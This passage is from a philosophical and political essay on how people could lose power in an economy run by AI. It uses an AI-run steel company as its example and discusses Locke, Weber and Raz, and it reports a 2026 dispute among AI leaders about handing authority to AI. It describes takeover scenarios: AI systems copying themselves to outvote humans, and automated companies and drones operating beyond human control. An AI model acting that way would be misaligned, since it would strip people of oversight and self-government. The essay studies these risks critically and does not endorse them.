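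The evidence from oil is disputed. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the more a country depended on oil, the less democratic it tended to be (*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, 2001). Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons mix up the effects of oil with other differences between countries (*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, 2011). When they followed individual countries over much longer periods, they found no sign that more oil led to more dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over income that foreign companies had kept (*The Big Oil Change*, 2014).

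If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. AI profits that went straight to a government would then endanger democracy more than profits that went to millions of shareholders.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had been a democracy for generations, with strong trade unions and an effective civil service, when companies found a large oil field off its coast in 1969. The government puts its oil income into a public fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year. Botswana became independent only in 1966 and found diamonds the next year, but it has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years.

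These cases show that sudden wealth need not destroy democracy. They are less useful for understanding an economy without human workers, because both governments needed their people. Norwegians still do most of their country's work, and the fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget.

Qatar is closer in one respect, because foreigners do nearly all the work in private companies and citizens pay no income tax. The citizens live well, but the emir holds most of the power. The country could not do without its foreign workers, but they have no vote. Qatar therefore counts against the idea that a country treats people well only if it needs their labour, and against the idea that being needed brings power. Its citizens' position resembles relative disempowerment, though the emir still relies on human officials and soldiers.

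Drago and Laine propose making AI safer without putting it under central control, spreading AI tools that make individuals more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions. These tools could preserve people's bargaining power for a time, but would stop doing so if machines could eventually do everything without people. In the long run, people would therefore have to rely mostly on institutions.

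### Could voters act in time?

People still earn about half of American income, staff every government and cast all the votes, so they could use that power to protect themselves before they lose it. California has started to do this. In September 2026 it barred employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers and required them to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

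The state's main union federation attributed these laws to workers' demands. The laws are thus an example of the influence people would lose if they stopped working. They are also fairly weak, because an employer may be able to comply by having a manager approve whatever the AI system recommends.

Voters might act too late because output and incomes could both rise in the early stages, even as people's influence fell. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Voters could use these figures to notice the change while they still had time to respond.

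The greater difficulty is that protections would have to outlast people's power to defend them. India's princes lost their pensions despite a constitutional guarantee. A promise of income would be safer if people also kept some practical power. For example, the city with five days of water could require human approval to restart its supply and keep a spare system that people knew how to run. But the approval rule would make the city's service slower than that of rivals without one.

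Control also depends on who can vote. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots win legal rights, run for office and eventually outnumber people in the electorate. People then lose political power even though they can still vote. In a country with ten million human voters, an AI system that could make eleven million voting copies of itself would have a majority. Laws against AI personhood would prevent this while they stayed in force. A country could also give AI systems the right to own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, without giving them the vote.

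### Advisers that work for people

Loyal AI advisers could solve part of the problem of checking. In the company that makes a million decisions a day, an AI auditor could read all of them and show shareholders the 20 that matter most. Other advisers could explain a new law to a voter or warn a minister that a bill would have an unexpected effect. With such help, ordinary shareholders and voters might understand large organisations better than they do now, and so have more control over them.

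Shareholders would then have to trust the auditor. Hiring several auditors would help only if they did not all miss the same problems, so shareholders would be safer choosing auditors from different developers, and none from the developer of the AI manager.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its user's intentions would not be enough, because every system could do what its user asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people wanted. A loyal AI adviser could see the drift coming and warn its user. That would help people who are still able to act, such as a minister with a working police force, but a person with no job, vote or property might understand the problem and still be unable to do anything about it.

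AI advisers would also help whoever employed them. If a dictator's adviser was as capable and loyal as everyone else's, the dictator would still have the army. Loyal AI would therefore protect people best if they had it while power was still widely spread.

### When nobody is in charge

No one directs the world economy today, but it serves people fairly well because most of what it makes has to please human buyers, and companies need human workers. In a machine-only economy, both influences would be gone, and competition among machines would determine what gets produced. In Critch's production web scenario, for example, each company could change course, but a rival would take its place.

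Nobody in such an economy passes any of the three tests for the economy as a whole. Each owner may be able to stop one company, but not the whole economy, and replacing the company's managers achieves little if the new ones face the same pressure. Military competition could work the same way. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, governments program drones to retaliate automatically when an opponent crosses a boundary. Each leader could loosen the rules but fears looking weak, and the fighting continues even as people die out.

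Governments have sometimes overcome this kind of pressure by imposing the same rule on all competitors. In the 1840s, a British cotton mill that shortened its working day risked losing business to mills that did not. In 1847, Parliament passed an act limiting women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Its sponsor, John Fielden, owned one of the country's largest cotton firms. Competing mills had to follow the same limit once the act took effect, and the industry kept growing.

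Parliament could do this because the mills could not easily leave Britain and it had inspectors to enforce the law. A company run by software could move its registration in days, so a similar rule for AI companies would need the agreement of every country that could host them. Only a few countries make advanced chips and host large data centres, and they might be able to enforce a rule together while everyone else still depended on them. They would have much less chance of doing so once machines could build chip plants anywhere.

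## By what right could anyone rule it?

Suppose an AI system runs a steel company that owns mines, mills and 10,000 robots. The company's charter requires it to keep growing. Its last shareholder is an old woman with no children. The state normally takes the property of someone who dies without heirs or a will, but this company's rules cancel her stake when she dies, as American law may already allow. After her death the robots keep working and other automated companies keep buying the steel. Two thousand people live beside the river downstream of the mills.

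The AI system controls the company, since it directs everything and nobody can replace it. Whether anyone has a duty to obey it is a separate question. Philosophers have traced such duties to consent, votes, ownership, delegation and better judgement, but nearly all assumed that the rulers and the ruled were both human.

### Believing in a ruler

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber classified governments by why people accept them. People may obey because things have always been done that way, because they revere an extraordinary leader, or because the ruler gained office under rules they regard as valid. The villagers might accept the steel company because it has run the valley for 80 years, because its founder is a local hero, or because its registration papers are in order.

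Weber was describing what people believe about a ruler's right to rule, such as the once common belief that God had chosen the king. His three types help to predict whether people will obey, much as Hume's remarks on opinion do, but they cannot show that people ought to. If the company's only subjects were robots with no beliefs about its right to rule, Weber's idea of legitimacy would not apply to it.

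The steel company comes closest to Weber's third type, rule by law. Weber noticed that officials in such an organisation follow rules, but the person at the top, such as a monarch or an elected president, is never merely an official. That person can decide what the organisation is for. The shareholder held this position, and nobody has replaced her.

### Consent and votes

The English philosopher John Locke, in *The Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), defined political power as a right to make and enforce laws "only for the public good". He argued that because people are naturally free and equal, nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent".

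The companies that buy the steel have consented only to their contracts. A railway that agrees to carry ore for $50 a tonne owes the company that service and nothing more. The company could ask its 10,000 robots whether they accept its rule, and all of them might say yes. But if it had trained them to say yes, their answer would be evidence only that the training had worked.

The case for rule by consent would be stronger if AI systems could refuse, but consent would still be hard to pass on. Locke held that a father cannot bind his children by his own agreement, so each new generation has to consent for itself. By that reasoning, a new robot would have to as well. An exact copy of an AI system that had signed an agreement is harder to classify, because it would remember signing and might have the same reasons to keep its word.

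Votes can give a government authority even over people who voted against it. Suppose that in the shareholder's lifetime, parliament voted by 60 to 40 to put the company in charge of the valley's water. The company would then have had a right to set water limits, which came from voters who could take it back by electing a new parliament. Locke thought legislators could not give their law-making power to anyone else, because the people had only lent it to them. Even on a more permissive view, the arrangement would lose its democratic basis when parliament stopped meeting, because voters could no longer repeal it and its survival would no longer be any evidence that they accepted it.

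AI systems could be the new electorate. If they have interests of their own, they have a claim to a say in decisions that bind them. But a company that can copy its own supporters could win any election. Giving each original system and its copies one vote between them would prevent this, though copies that had come to want different things would still have to share that vote.

### What a deed covers

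The company might not need anyone's consent if it used only its own property. In his chapter on property, Locke argued that people own their labour and come to own unclaimed things by working on them. He also counted the grass his horse had eaten and the turf his servant had cut as his own. By that reasoning, the ore that robots dug belonged to the shareholder while she was alive.

After her death, the argument no longer establishes who the owner is. If the robots are like horses, their labour would add to a master's property, but they have no master. If they are more like people, they own their labour, and the company has been taking it. The company could still own the mine by law, but its title would then depend on whoever has the authority to make the law.

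Locke also required anyone who claimed unowned land to leave "enough, and as good" for others. A company whose charter requires endless growth will eventually violate this condition. If the company held 1 percent of the usable land and expanded by 20 percent a year, it would occupy all of that land in about 25 years. Locke allowed very unequal holdings once people used money, but only because he thought they had agreed to money and its consequences, which people who take no part in the economy have not done.

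Even a flawless legal claim to property gives the owner a right over things, not over other people. A factory owner may keep the neighbours out of the factory but may not tell them how to run their homes. In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), the American philosopher Morris Cohen objected that this distinction is less clear in practice, since whoever owns what others need to live can make them obey. His point is a good reason to limit ownership, but it does not turn the power that comes with ownership into a right to rule.

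### Instructions from the dead

The company also couldn't justify ruling the villagers by claiming to carry out its founder's wishes. She could pass on only the authority she had, and her right to direct the company did not extend to the villagers. Similarly, if a dying woman asks a friend to feed her cat, the friend may have a duty to feed it but gains no right to order the neighbours to buy cat food.

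It is less clear whether the instruction still binds the company itself. Under the common law, an agent's authority normally ends when the person who gave it dies. Wills and trusts continue, but living people benefit from or supervise them. In the 1720s the English merchant Thomas Betton left money to ransom British captives in Turkey and North Africa. By the nineteenth century hardly any captives remained, so a court redirected the money to schools. The steel company's founder may have wanted growth because it meant cheap steel for people, though no court remains to decide whether she did. If she did, continuing to grow after the last customer has gone would follow her instruction without serving its purpose, as stockpiling ransom money would have done in Betton's case.

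Thomas Jefferson held that one generation has no right to bind the next. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used life expectancy tables to calculate that most adults alive at any time would die within about 19 years, and concluded that laws and constitutions should expire after that long. Madison replied that this would cause constant uncertainty, that later generations benefit from what earlier ones build, and that people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it.

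Madison's reply explains why Americans might have a duty to follow a constitution older than any of them. They benefit from it and can amend it. Neither is true of the steel company's charter. A charter that the founder's descendants could amend would have a much stronger claim to authority, even if they left it unchanged for centuries.

The dead may have interests that the living should respect. If so, the AI system would have some reason to keep growing, but that reason would have to be weighed against the harm the growth did. Only the founder could release the company from its promise to her, and she is dead. Still, it would be strange if her death made the promise more binding than it was when she could have changed her mind.

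### Ruling because it knows better

An AI system might claim authority simply because it makes better decisions. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most careful version of this idea. The problem, as Raz puts it in *The Problem of Authority*, is what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the "service conception", is that authority must serve the people it directs. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions that it clearly includes:

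- People act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directions than by deciding for themselves.
- The matter is not one where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.
- The authority bases its directions on those same reasons.

Obeying an AI system might make sense if it makes better decisions than the person obeying it. Suppose a farmer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about when to open a sluice and gets 70 right. An AI system gets 90 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. They disagree 34 times, and the AI system is right in 27 of those cases. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she gets 70 right. If she tosses a coin to settle each disagreement, she gets 80 on average. If she always follows it, she gets 90, but then its directions replace her own judgement, which is what Raz thinks an authority's directions are supposed to do.

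On this view, a company can have authority over some matters and not others. The steel company might have authority over the timing of trains on a shared track, because every company that uses the track wants to avoid collisions, but that would not give it authority over the river. Its skill at making steel does not make it a better judge of how much steel there should be. Its order to build another mill fails the third condition, because the order is based on the charter's growth requirement and not on any reason the villagers have.

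Under the second condition, some choices remain a person's own even when a much wiser adviser could make them. A dating service might be able to choose a woman's husband better than she could, but the choice is still hers. People may feel the same about choosing their government. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* goes further and argues that Raz's test does not correctly identify when a democracy is legitimate. Even if a parliament passes a worse tax law than an expert would have written, citizens may still have a duty to pay because they had an equal part in choosing it.

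Kirby also considers whether Raz's account needs a fourth condition, that people must reliably believe that the authority meets the other three. This condition would matter a great deal if the authority were an AI system far more intelligent than they are. Mistakes in deciding what an economy should be for are much harder to count than the farmer's floods, so the AI system could be right without giving people good grounds to think so.

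### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about better judgement in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. She linked this to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he also described one possible future economy in which AI systems share out resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they decided worse, which is close to Raz's second condition.

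Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central ruler could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

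Two of Amodei's rivals had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch". According to Castro, Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei called handing government to AI a "terrible idea" too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*.

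All three men therefore publicly reject better judgement as a sufficient ground for rule. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product as everyone else. He distinguishes governing from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and has mixed views on how far to automate tasks. The distinction is clear for driving a car but less clear for managing a city's water, which includes deciding who goes short in a drought. A machine-only economy could come about as AI systems took over a long series of such tasks, without anyone handing over the government.

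Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, attacks a related view that he calls the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share it because they think machine rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Even if machines did take control, that would not give them a right to rule. Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

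After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement but reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

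An officer who approves every strike an AI system recommends is "involved" but may control very little. "Human control" also leaves open which humans have it, so a dictator with an obedient robot army would count.

### Can a robot have a duty to obey?

Only a being that can have reasons can have a reason to obey. A drill runs when a person switches it on, but it does not obey. If all the steel company's robots are like drills, the company controls them but has no authority over them, legitimate or otherwise. An economy made up only of such machines would have no rulers or subjects.

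A being has interests if things can go well or badly for it, which is different from being able to act on reasons. A newborn baby has interests but cannot yet follow an order. An AI system might be able to plan and weigh arguments without having interests. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system would have reasons of its own or only goals that somebody gave it. Some followers of Immanuel Kant think the ability to act on principles is enough for a system to have its own reasons. Other philosophers think that nothing can matter to a being that cannot be harmed or helped.

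If AI systems have no interests, the steel company's growth benefits nobody inside the company. The villagers could switch it off, or take it over and make ploughs, without wronging any of its machines, and they would have no obligation to follow its charter.

If AI systems do have interests, the company has to justify itself to them. It would be hard to show that they have reason to obey an order to work until they wear out after a year so that the company can grow slightly faster. But AI systems could set up a legitimate government among themselves, either because they freely consent to it or because they need it to share electricity without blackouts. That government could then have authority over them without human involvement, though it would still have none over the villagers. If AI systems have interests, people would also lose the right to switch them off at will, and a living shareholder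 might turn out to have owned beings that nobody should own.

Holding authority may require more than following it does. Raz thinks an authority creates duties by expressing an intention to do so. A traffic light intends nothing, but it gives drivers a reason to stop because it carries the authority of the human officials in a highway department. Similarly, if the AI system that runs the steel company has no intentions of its own, it could pass on the authority of a parliament or an owner, but could have none once they were gone. A system with intentions could meet Raz's condition, but would still need one of the other grounds for authority.

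Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system has interests, and a mistake in either direction could be serious. People might give up their land to machines that could never benefit from it, or treat billions of beings as tools.

### People who live beside the economy

The villagers downstream don't work for the steel company, buy from it or own any of it. They fish and grow their own food. Suppose the river carries 1,000 units of water a year, the company takes 990, and the villagers need 30.

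They have not agreed to this. Locke thought that living in a country, or even travelling on its roads, could count as silent consent to its government. Hume gave the best-known reply in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a poor peasant who cannot afford to leave his country to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who would drown if he tried to get off. Staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. Villagers who stayed where they were would be in the same position if machines occupied most of the land.

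The company may still have authority over the villagers in narrow matters. If its sensors predict floods far better than they can, an order to move to high ground gives them a good reason to go. Raz's account explains both this authority and why it gives the company no right to take their water.

The company does not need the villagers, so by the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues it would have little incentive to look after them. But the villagers' claim to water does not depend on their being useful to the company. Babies contribute nothing to the economy, and nobody thinks that entitles a factory to take their drinking water. Locke's rule about leaving enough for others supports the villagers, and in his *First Treatise of Government* he added that people with no other way to survive have a right to part of what others can spare. Here the company would have to give up 20 units, or about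 2 percent of the water it uses.

Locke also thought it wrong to use someone's desperate need to make him a servant. The company could deliver the 20 units on condition that the villagers obeyed it, and they would probably agree. But the company would have gained their obedience in much the same way as a robber with a knife does.

The villagers might even have a better claim to govern the company than it has to govern them. They can consent to laws, vote on them and change them, and a community can normally decide what happens to property that nobody owns. If the robots have interests, the villagers would have to take those into account and perhaps give the robots a say. The villagers would still need some way to make the company comply.
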